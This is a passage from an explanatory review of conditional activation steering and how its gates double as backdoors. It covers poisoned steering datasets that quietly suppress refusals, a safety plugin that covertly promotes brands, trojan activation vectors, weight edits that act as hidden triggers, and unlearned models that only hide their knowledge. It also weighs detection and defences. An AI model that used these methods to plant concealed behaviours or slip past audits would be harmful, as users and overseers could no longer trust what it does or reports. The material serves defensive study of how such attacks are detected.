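CAST's gate is either open or closed for a whole answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a learned gate. At each layer, a linear probe trained to distinguish unwanted text, such as insults, from neutral text gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and the program applies that fraction of the steering. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike the examples used to build it.

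*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that works on top of CAST or the learned gate and selects which of the numbers in the residual stream to change. A first test, run once in advance, keeps only the numbers whose values reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text. A second test runs at every token, and GAPS changes a number only if its current value is more likely in unwanted text than in wanted text. Suppose a number averages 3 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with equal spread. The boundary is then 1.5, so GAPS would steer a value of 2 and leave a value of 1 alone.

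The researchers compared the methods at the best settings that kept the model's loss of ability within a fixed limit. Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma-3-4B's continuations were toxic. The learned gate alone reduced this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. Adding GAPS to CAST had a smaller effect, reducing the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. GAPS also makes the intervention harder to recognise in recorded activations, because the program no longer adds the same list of numbers each time.

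Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, removed the threshold altogether. They multiply the activation by a matrix Δ to produce the steering vector:

h' = h + λ·Δh

They build Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They meet the first requirement with a null-space constraint, which makes Δ respond only to directions in which a sample of harmless activations has components close to zero. These directions are the null space. In the two-number example, if all harmless activations lie along (0, 1), Δ ignores the second number. If it turns (3, 4) into r, it turns (0, 4) into zero and (1, 4) into a third of r, so the push grows gradually with the first number, whereas CAST's switches on all at once.

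Sheng and colleagues tested three models against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On average, AlphaSteer blocked 92% to 98% and CAST blocked 67% to 81%. AlphaSteer also left mathematics scores nearly unchanged, while all three models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers attribute those scores to a gate that misclassified the problems as malicious. That may not be the full explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B still solved 37% and 65% of the problems when the researchers added their own refusal vector to every prompt. CAST's behaviour vector, or its strength, may have contributed.

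Canesse and colleagues found that AlphaSteer has worse side effects than this suggests. It lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points in four models, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 26.2% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, mostly because they shared the same structure. A likely reason is that the constraint protects only inputs that resemble the harmless sample.

### The same gate in a backdoor

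Conditional steering and backdoors have the same two requirements: a strong effect on chosen prompts and no effect on others. CAST's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts therefore correspond to a backdoor's attack success rate with and without the trigger. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised refusals of harmless prompts by 1.4 points. The refusal backdoor that Li, Huang and colleagues trained into Llama-2 raised refusals without the trigger by 2.2 points. The two increases are of the same order, though the models and prompts differ. Any change to conditional steering that reduces its effect on harmless prompts would also make a backdoor built this way less likely to activate without its trigger.

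Sheng and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that someone could reverse the refusal vector and use their method for jailbreaks or backdoors. Others have already built attacks from the same components. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) applies a steering vector only when a detector finds the trigger, and *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) uses a null-space constraint to keep a weight edit dormant on normal inputs.

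If an operator announces that an assistant refuses legal questions, anyone can check the rule by sending it legal questions and closely related ones, but testers do not know where to look when the condition is concealed. Even a disclosed gate needs testing, because an honest label describes only the condition that the developer intended. A gate labelled "harmful requests" may respond to the form of a question instead, as the harmless lookalikes showed.

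The choice of condition also matters, because a health assistant has an obvious reason to refuse questions about other subjects but none to behave differently when a user mentions a particular employer. Testers can easily hit a broad topic by accident, so an attacker would prefer something rarer. The published tests of CAST used broad categories and found distinctive ones easier to isolate, so they do not show how well the method would work with a narrow cue.

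Whether users notice the steering depends on the behaviour it produces. A user who is refused knows it and can ask elsewhere, but a slanted recommendation gives no sign that anything has happened. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate their method with a vector that makes a model bring up pears and a gate that applies the vector only when the prompt is about fruit. Making the model bring up a company's product instead would require different example texts but the same mechanism.

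### What the condition vector reveals

An inspector who has the model, the condition vector and the layer where it is applied can run many prompts, calculate each one's similarity to the vector, and read the prompts at both ends of the ranking. If questions about one country cluster at one end, that country is probably the condition. To tell which end activates the steering, the inspector also needs the threshold and the direction of the comparison.

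The ranking is useful because it includes near misses. In the earlier example, (1, 4) scores 0.24 and (2, 4) scores 0.45. Neither opens the gate, so the model's answers would look normal, but the second prompt's higher score means it is closer to opening it. The inspector can therefore search for the trigger by changing prompts in ways that raise the score, without having seen the hidden behaviour. With a learned gate, the inspector can also use each token's score to see which words matter.

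Reading the vector without running prompts is less reliable. One technique lists the words that a vector would make the model more likely to write. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) applied it to steering vectors and found many interpretable words, though vectors produced by training were less clear than those that arose naturally. A condition vector may be even harder to interpret, because it is meant to recognise a prompt, not produce words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An inspector could try giving a condition vector to one of these models, but current versions give vague answers and sometimes invent things, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026).

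A vector can also combine several concepts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, separated these concepts by training a small sparse autoencoder on thousands of differences between paired activations. They found components related to refusal in a vector for unsafe answers, and removing these components changed the model's behaviour. The method requires the texts the developer used to make the vector. An inspector without those texts has only the vector itself, and many different sets of components add up to the same vector.

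An attacker has good reason to withhold the vector. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) treats a direction in the activations as a backdoor's secret key. Some implants have no separate condition vector to find. AlphaSteer spreads its condition across a matrix, although an inspector could still look for prompts that make Δh unusually long. Kasliwal and colleagues wrote selective refusal into less than 5% of a model's weights, which leaves an ordinary model file with no gate in the surrounding code.

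### When only the outputs are visible

Someone who can only send prompts and read answers cannot tell which prompts are closer to the trigger, because (1, 4) and (2, 4) both produce a normal answer. The tester has to guess topics or draw prompts at random, which can work if the condition is broad. If legal questions make up 1% of ordinary prompts, a random test of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the tester may not notice one refusal among 300 answers, and could not identify the cause from the refusal alone, because ordinary safety training, a hidden instruction or a separate filter could produce the same refusal.

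No method of testing outputs is guaranteed to find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) used digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, to build backdoors that no efficient test of a model's outputs can detect. The trigger works like a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key, and an almost valid signature has no effect. CAST offers an attacker much less protection. Its gate opens for a region of similar prompts, so a tester who tries a prompt similar to the intended ones has a fair chance of opening it.

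Full access helps detection but does not guarantee it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that one backdoor stays hidden from an efficient auditor who has every weight and all the training data. The proof covers a simple type of model based on random features, not language models.

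## Steering vectors and plugins from third parties

Lee and colleagues computed their own condition and behaviour vectors, but users can also download vectors made by others. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hugging Face already hosts ready-made vectors for several open models. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on a user's own computer, can apply a downloaded vector with a single option. People still share far fewer vectors than whole models.

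An attacker can interfere with steering at several points. Researchers have added harmful vectors to a running model and altered the texts from which users compute a vector. They have also built a malicious plugin, a package of vectors and the code that applies them, which is the only one of the three attacks that contains a gate.

### A harmful vector without a trigger

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023), originally titled *Backdoor Activation Attack*, describes steering vectors that are added while a model is running to push it towards false, toxic, biased or harmful answers. These vectors reduced the share of harmful requests refused from 75.6% to 48.3% for Llama-2-7B, and from 81.9% to 1.7% for Vicuna-7B, another open model.

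In Wang and Shu's attack, the steering vector acts on every prompt once the attacker has added it. The attack therefore has no input trigger, despite the paper's original title, and is ordinary steering with a harmful aim. When Wang and Shu write that their vectors "can be triggered at inference time", they are referring to when the attacker adds them.

Li, Huang and colleagues nevertheless include it in their collection of backdoors and list the activation vector as the trigger. Their success rates with and without the trigger therefore compare a steered model with an unsteered one. For Llama-2-7B, the success rate on harmful requests without the trigger is 24.42%, exactly the share that the unmodified model in the original study did not refuse. The rate without the trigger cannot measure leakage, because the unsteered model has no implant.

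Their own tests also found the attack less reliable than the original figures suggest. With openly worded harmful requests, steering slightly lowered the success rate on Llama-2-13B, from 28.3% to 25.4%. When the prompt offered the same model a choice between two answers, steering raised the rate from 25.2% to 98.5%. The best steering strength varied across models and tasks, so an attacker would have to search for it each time.

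Because the vector is always active, behavioural tests can detect it if they run through the same code that applies it. On 100 harmful requests, a tester would expect about 24 compliant answers from the original Llama-2-7B and about 52 from the steered one. Wang and Shu suggest checking that a deployed model comes with no additional files. This could work for a service that is not supposed to steer its model, but not for someone who has installed a steering vector on purpose.

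### Altered texts and an honest calculation

Aidakhmetov and colleagues study a user who wants a harmless effect, such as answers in lower case, and downloads a dataset to make a steering vector for it. The dataset has 20 pairs of texts, and each pair has one text with the instruction to write in lower case and one without. The attacker leaves the instruction unchanged but alters 4–6% of the tokens, mostly by swapping words for near synonyms, such as "concise" for "short". The attacker chooses these changes so that the resulting vector also points away from refusal.

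Suppose, as a simplified example, that the residual stream had only two numbers, the first for refusal and the second for lower case. A clean vector for lower-case writing might be (0, 5.4). A poisoned vector of (−2, 5) has almost the same length and still pushes the model strongly towards lower case, but it also makes the model less likely to refuse.

The researchers tested four effects (Spanish, French, lower case and bold text) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20–55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors of the same strength. Compliance rose most with the lower-case vector on Llama, from 4% to 55%, although repeated runs of the attack varied by about 13 points. With that poisoned vector, Llama also answered 91% of harmless prompts in lower case, compared with 83% with the clean one. Across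 all eight combinations of effect and model, poisoning changed how often the advertised effect appeared by at most 11 points. Lower case on Gemma is a poor test of stealth, because even the clean vector worked on only 14% of prompts and a user would probably have discarded it.

Like Wang and Shu's vectors, a poisoned vector has no gate, so the program adds it to every prompt. The vector suppresses refusal, but this is visible only on harmful requests, because the model has no reason to refuse harmless ones. Any harmful request is therefore, in effect, a trigger. A user who tests only the advertised effect will not find the damage, but one who also sends harmful requests with and without the vector has a good chance of finding it.

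### Why a matching vector proves little

Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume a careful user. Their attacker publishes the texts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector comes from those texts. The user can check the certificate by recomputing the vector from the texts.

Recomputing the vector from the published texts gives the same vector, which confirms that the publisher did the arithmetic correctly. But the attacker altered the texts beforehand, so the recomputed vector is just as harmful. The check would catch only a cruder attack, in which someone replaced the vector but left the texts unaltered.

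The user needs to compare the dataset with something the attacker did not write. If the attacker altered an existing dataset, the user can compare it with an older copy. The user can also write a few dozen new texts for the same effect, compute a second vector from them, and check whether the two vectors affect refusals differently.

Reading the texts is less promising. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful or tampered entries, and it flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts and none of 320 clean ones. Eleven of the 17 came from one sentence in which the new noun happened to raise concerns about child safety. Counting flagged texts understates the audit's usefulness, since one flag could be enough to reject a dataset. That rule would have caught at most 17 of the 24 poisoned datasets the texts came from. An attacker could also run the same audit before publication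 and replace any text it flagged.

### Checking the direction of a vector

The direction of the vector is a better clue than the wording of the texts. The clean vectors were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities between −0.10 and 0.10. The poisoned ones had average similarities of 0.22 to 0.59 with the opposite of that direction. A user who knows the refusal direction r, scaled to length 1, can remove this part of any downloaded vector:

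v' = v − (v·r) r

In the two-number example, this turns (−2, 5) into (0, 5). In the experiments, it removed on average 82% of the rise in compliance with harmful requests and changed the advertised effect by at most 9 points. A limit on the similarity also remained effective in the one case where the researchers let the attack adapt to it. When the poisoned vector's similarity had to stay below 0.10, the model complied with 5.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector.

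However, a steering vector can have a suspicious direction without anyone having tampered with it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested ordinary vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, these vectors raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In every model except the smallest, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar side effect from vectors that make a model more compliant or help it write in the JSON data format.

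The direction check can therefore warn a user that a vector is dangerous, but it cannot show whether the publisher intended the danger. As a test for tampering, it could have a much higher false-positive rate than it had on the clean vectors for languages and formatting. It also covers only refusal, so it could miss a vector that slants product recommendations.

### A safety plugin that also advertises

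Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built a plugin that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, as advertised, but also promote a brand when someone asks a shopping question. They compare the risk to that of add-ons sold for image generators. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, had shown that such an add-on can produce harmful images only when the user supplies a secret key. The language-model plugin's trigger is a topic, so ordinary users set it off without help from the attacker.

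The plugin contains a refusal vector, a brand vector and a gate that selects which one to add. The gate transforms the residual stream at the last token into another vector and measures its magnitude. If the magnitude is above a threshold, the plugin adds the brand vector. Otherwise, it adds the refusal vector.

Unlike CAST's gate, this one always applies one of its two vectors under the published rule, even to a question about medieval history. If it applies the refusal vector to harmless questions, the model might refuse them, as Hermes 2 Pro did with 92% of harmless prompts when Lee and colleagues steered it all the time. Yan and colleagues included a training penalty that should limit changes to other answers, but they report no test on questions that involve neither shopping nor harm. A user could easily run such a test, and it might expose the plugin without any search for a brand.

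The researchers tested five models with six brands. The table averages their results over the brands. The "honest plugin" contains only the refusal function.

| Model | Brand mentions: no plugin | Brand mentions: honest plugin | Brand mentions: malicious plugin | Refusals: no plugin | Refusals: brand vector alone | Refusals: malicious plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 31.5% | 30.4% | 80.7% | 74% | 58.3% | 100% |
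| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 26.7% | 94.1% | 84% | 81.3% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.1% | 30.0% | 81.1% | 16% | 16.0% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.0% | 41.5% | 75.2% | 96% | 96.0% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 35.9% | 33.3% | 76.7% | 92% | 68.7% | 96% |

The honest and malicious plugins had identical refusal rates in every model, so a user who tests only the advertised function cannot tell them apart. The gate contributes to this match. When the researchers combined brand promotion with a refusal method but no gate, the refusal rate was 56% to 68%, compared with 100% for the gated plugin. Yan and colleagues also say that brand promotion alone sharply reduces refusals. Their figures support this for LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but in Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B the refusal rate did not change for any brand.

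### How strong the brand effect is

With the plugin, LLaMA-3.1-8B mentioned Coca-Cola in 97.8% of its answers to shopping questions, which is the paper's headline success rate. Without it, the model did so in 26.7% of answers, so the plugin raised the rate by 71 points. Refusals rose from 84% to 98%. On the same model, mentions of Nike rose from 48.9% to 100%. High baselines are common, and Qwen-2.5-7B mentioned Nike in 60% of its answers without the plugin.

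The number of prompts is small. The reported percentages fit a test of 45 shopping questions and 50 harmful requests. Coca-Cola mentions would then have risen from 12 answers to 44, too large a rise to reasonably put down to chance. The smallest rise, for Adidas on Qwen-2.5-14B, would be from 24 answers to 32, which could be chance. Fifty harmful requests are also few enough that the test could miss a gate that sends a few per cent of such requests to the wrong vector.

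Counting mentions is a crude measure because an answer that advises against a drink also mentions it. Yan and colleagues also report the share of mentions that were positive, which rose from 41.7% to 95.5% for Coca-Cola on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Combining the two measures, about 5 of 45 answers were favourable without the plugin and about 42 of 45 with it, a larger effect than the increase in mentions alone. They also trained the brand vector to suppress competitors, but did not report whether competitors appeared less often.

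These results suggest a simple behavioural test. A user could ask ten shopping questions with and without the plugin and count every brand in the answers. At the rates for Coca-Cola, the original model would mention it in about three of the ten answers and the altered model in almost all of them. The main obstacle is that people who install a safety plugin have no reason to ask about soft drinks.

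### The audit and the claim that detectors fail

Yan and colleagues audited eight libraries for applying or distributing steering vectors, including llama.cpp and the one that Lee and colleagues released with CAST. None had digital signatures or hash checks, and none limited the size of an intervention. All eight let plugins read and change the residual stream at any layer, and seven gave plugins access to files. Four could run arbitrary code when opening a vector file. Yan and colleagues attribute this to pickle, a Python file format that allows it, although their table lists only other formats for one of the four, EasySteer.

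Some of these findings are less alarming than they sound, because a steering library has to change the residual stream and Python programs can normally access files. The missing signatures and hash checks are a clearer weakness, because without them users have no built-in way to notice that someone has replaced a file.

The paper also states that existing detection methods can hardly identify the plugin, but it reports no experiment that tested a detector on it. It says that weight checks, semantic filtering and monitoring of perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text) fail in all eight libraries. The audit found that the libraries do not filter inputs and outputs or monitor perplexity, so it does not show whether such checks would work if someone added them. A weight check would miss the plugin, however, because the weights do not change.

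The researchers tried different steering strengths and found that a moderate one promotes the brand without making the text much less fluent. This makes it plausible that a perplexity monitor would miss the plugin, but it doesn't show whether methods that inspect activations or vectors would miss it too. The researchers did not try one such method, which is to list the words that a vector makes more likely. It seems promising here because they trained the brand vector to raise the probability of the brand's name.

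### An undocumented defence

Yan and colleagues propose a runtime defence called Scrubbing, which they say reduces the attack success rate by 80%. They describe it as suppressing abnormal changes to the activations and making the changes from layer to layer orthogonal (at right angles to one another). They give no procedure for doing this and no table of results. They also do not specify which model or brand the 80% refers to, or how often the defence interferes with legitimate steering.

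It is also unclear what the figure measures. If the defence cut the 97.8% rate for Coca-Cola by four fifths, the model would mention the brand in about 20% of answers, which is below the 26.7% rate before the tampering. If it removed four fifths of the rise caused by the plugin, the rate would be about 41%. A defence that blocks unusual additions might also block the refusal vector that the user wanted. Readers can't judge whether Scrubbing works without these details.

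### What signatures, hashes, size limits and logs would catch

Signing tools already existed when Yan and colleagues did their audit. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool that can sign models in any format. The OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the tool, describes signing as creating a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. If publishers signed their steering vectors, users could detect files that had been replaced after signing and refuse files from unknown publishers.

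A signature does not protect users from a malicious publisher. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), signing confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended. A malicious plugin would pass this check because its creator intended the brand vector, and a poisoned dataset would pass for the same reason. Signed records of a file's history could help more. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to make such metadata tamper-proof. If the record for a steering dataset included its earlier versions, a user could compare them and see which words had changed.

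A hash detects any change to a file, but without a signature it does not identify who published the file. The hash is useful only if the user gets the expected hash from somewhere the attacker does not control. A hash of the model's weights would detect none of the three attacks, and a hash of the vector file would not detect a vector that the serving program adds from elsewhere.

Limits on intervention size would stop a crude attack that overwhelms the model's normal activations. They would probably miss vectors made from the poisoned datasets, because in seven of eight cases the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. In the eighth it was 1.78 times as long, mainly because the clean vector was unusually short. Nobody has tested a limit on the brand plugin, but its training penalises long vectors, and any limit must be high enough to allow the refusal vector.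 *Steering in the Shadows* describes an attack that limits the total disturbance but still changes behaviour greatly, because it concentrates the disturbance on the most sensitive layers and tokens.

A log of everything added to the residual stream would be most informative about the plugin. It would show one vector on harmful requests and a different one on shopping questions, although the plugin's description promises only a refusal function. An inspector could notice this without knowing the brand. The log would also reveal Wang and Shu's attack if the service is not supposed to steer its model. With a poisoned dataset, the log would show the expected vector on every prompt, and nothing would look unusual unless someone also checked the vector's direction. The logging program must be outside the plugin's control, since a plugin that can run code and write files could alter the log.

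## Fixed vectors that act like backdoors, and weight edits that act like steering

A steering vector added to every prompt affects some prompts more than others, and the difference can be large enough to produce a backdoor. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports this effect as part of a study of why fine-tuned models often generalise far beyond their training examples. For instance, a model trained to pick the riskier of two options may later describe itself as a risk-taker, although none of its training examples labelled either option as risky.

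The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices to add to them. They then recorded what the trained matrices at one layer added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the tasks they compared, nearly all the contributions lay along a single line, so the training had in effect produced a steering vector. When the researchers trained a vector from scratch and left the weights unchanged, it generalised at least as well.

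### A backdoor without a gate of its own

A fixed vector can act like a backdoor, even though the same vector is added whether or not the trigger is present. In one of the tasks, the model had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. The researchers trained a single vector and added it at the last token of every prompt. With the vector added, the model's accuracy was close to 100% on new examples of the same kind.

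Their tentative explanation involves the attention block. At each token, the block computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value vector the block brings in. A steering vector changes the query, which may then match the trigger's key.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens that all match the query equally well, so that each supplies 10% of what the block brings in. If the steering vector raises the trigger's matching score from 0 to 4, the trigger's share becomes

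e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) ≈ 86%

If the trigger's value vector pushes the model towards risky choices, that push is now more than eight times as strong. In a prompt without the trigger, the same fixed vector changes the query, but no key matches the changed query especially well, so the attention shares stay near 10%.

To test this, the researchers kept the steering vector but replaced the last token's query vectors with those of the unsteered model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working. This indicates that the attention pattern is necessary for the backdoor, though they call the evidence preliminary.

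The model could not report its own backdoor, however. A second test measured whether the model would reveal that its choices depended on a trigger. Accuracy was lower than for the original model, both with the steering vector and with LoRA, although earlier work had obtained better results. The backdoor itself worked, so an auditor who relied on the model's answers about itself could have missed it.

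The researchers tested one model on a choice between two options, which they read from a single token. The result does not show that a fixed vector could make a model write flawed code throughout a long answer whenever a trigger appears. But it weakens the assumption that a modest behavioural test must reveal the main effect of a downloaded vector without a gate. A user who compared answers with and without this vector would see the risky choices only if the prompts included the trigger.

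Checking the vector's direction might not help either. If the attention explanation is right, the steering vector draws attention to the trigger, and the push towards risk comes from the trigger's own value vector. The steering vector could then have little in common with a known direction for risky behaviour. A list of known harmful vectors might also miss a new vector trained for the same purpose. In a different task, where the model learned a numerical function, vectors from five training runs with the same purpose had low cosine similarities with one another.

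### A weight edit that works as steering

The reverse is also possible, because a small change to the weights can act as conditional steering. A feed-forward block ends with an output matrix W. Let k be the list of its neurons' outputs at the current token (earlier, k stood for the key of a single neuron). The block adds Wk to the residual stream. Now choose a steering vector v and a list u with one number per neuron, and change the matrix to

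W' = W + v·uᵀ

The added term is a table in which every column is a multiple of v. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. With the new weights, the block adds

W'k = Wk + v(u·k)

The first part is what the block added before the edit. The second is the steering vector v, multiplied by a number that depends on the current activations. So u acts as the condition and v as the behaviour, and no extra code runs alongside the model.

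For example, let v = (0, −2) and u = (1, 0). If k = (3, 4), then u·k = 3 and the edit adds (0, −6) to the residual stream. If k = (0, 4), then u·k = 0 and the edit adds nothing. A clean input corresponds to the second case only if u·k is actually zero.

Like AlphaSteer's matrix and unlike CAST's gate, this edit has no threshold, so it still adds (0, −0.2) for k = (0.1, 4), though that may be too small to change the answer. For an edit to have almost no effect on clean inputs, u must be chosen so that u·k stays close to zero on them. SteerEdit, a method for writing a steering vector into the weights, aims to do this.

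The LoRA result also fits this formula. The trained additions had rank 64, so they could have pushed the activations in up to 64 independent directions, but their contribution was close to v(u·k) with a single v. That comparison did not include the backdoor task, so it is unclear whether LoRA learned the backdoor in the same way.

Researchers can also steer a model by editing its weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* makes two small fine-tunes, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite, and subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the result to the model's weights, or subtracting it, changes the model's behaviour. The method is the same as for a steering vector, but uses weights instead of activations. The paper uses it both to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment.

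### An AI-written repair

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave a harmless example of such an edit in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026). They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The small model's main problem was that it repeated the same lines until it hit the length limit. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with productive reasoning and a version that went in circles. It used these to compute, in the usual way, a steering vector for looping. It then changed 64 columns of the output matrix in each of two layers, so that those that had pushed the model towards looping now pushed it away. The share of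 answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

Every changed column moved along the same direction, so the edit to each layer has the form v·uᵀ, where v is the loop direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is a special case of context-dependent steering, which applies a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved the results further by keeping Astra's direction and training a new u, which they call a sensing vector.

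The direction of an edit matters as well as its size. In Astra's trials on practice problems, the unedited model solved about 9%, a control edit along a random direction raised this to 12.5%, and an edit of the final type raised it to 55%.

Barry then replaced Astra's eight-hour search for u with a calculation that took minutes. The aim was a u that pushed strongly on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. The new edit changed eight columns per layer, about an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. A backdoor also has to act strongly when its condition is met and hardly at all otherwise, but the condition here is a state that the model gets into while writing, so it doesn't depend on a particular word in the prompt.

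The repair shows less about adding new behaviour because, as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*, the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Astra also made only one attempt at each budget of test runs, and the results were uneven. With 25 runs of the model, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, so a repeat of the successful attempt might have turned out quite differently.

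The experiment also gives little reason to expect that an AI could find a hidden behaviour just by reading the weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, notes that Astra read raw numbers without tools only in much smaller networks. To repair Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. In a separate test, Astra had to spot which copy of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic, and it failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. After the researchers let it see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it picked the right copy in all three pairs it was given, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

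Someone who has the original weights could find an edit like this much more directly. The edited matrix is the sum of the original and v·uᵀ, so subtracting the original lets them recover the direction and the condition, apart from their scale.

### Neurons as ready-made gates

Neurons in the feed-forward block already work this way, each adding a fixed vector that is a column of W. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

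Under their interpretation, a conditional edit can involve just one neuron. If u is zero for every other neuron, v·uᵀ changes only the vector that this neuron adds. The neuron still fires on the same inputs as before, so its firing condition acts as the gate, and the edit adds nothing when the neuron outputs zero.

An inspector might be able to read such gates if neurons have clear roles. Researchers doubted that they do because many neurons fire on several unrelated inputs. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned the name.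 In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found similar structure in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

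Random text is an easy comparison when testing for backdoors, because a tester needs to know how a neuron responds to unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role involving tornadoes. An attacker would want a gate roughly like that rare role, because ordinary text would seldom trigger it and a short description of the neuron could omit it.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons for practical tasks. The neurons they chose by description generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons worked about as well as trained vectors for steering. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original model, neuron by neuron, also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

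### Gates that nobody planted

Some models contain gates of this kind even though no attacker put them there. Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computers. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. They describe the mechanism behind the methods that generalise best as similar to a backdoor.

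The usual test is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to a Chinese press report on the study, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026), some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

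The report describes two ways the knowledge stayed hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the internal computation. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary test work this way. In others, the right answer seems to form halfway through the layers, and later layers suppress it. In most of these models, neurons that are active on all kinds of text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, and in one they fire hundreds of times as strongly.

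Steering experiments support the idea that the knowledge is still there. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in a common direction. Removing only this direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Before the removal, these models would have appeared to have lost most of the answers, even on the more sensitive test. In several other cases, resetting a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

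Ranking the right answer first is easier than explaining how to carry out an attack, so these figures do not measure how much usable knowledge returned. But other tests suggest that unlearning can be shallow. In a 2024 experiment recounted by 新智元, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts, which could not be deduced from those, recovered to 88% of its original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models that had passed standard tests of forgetting produced different results when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

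Unlike a typical backdoored model, an unlearned model is triggered by a broad topic, such as cybersecurity, and its hidden response is a failure to answer. A tester can therefore find the behaviour by asking about that topic. A detector that inspects activations is less able to distinguish the two kinds of model. If it flags any model in which one topic pushes the activations in a fixed direction, it will also flag models whose developers were trying to make them safer.

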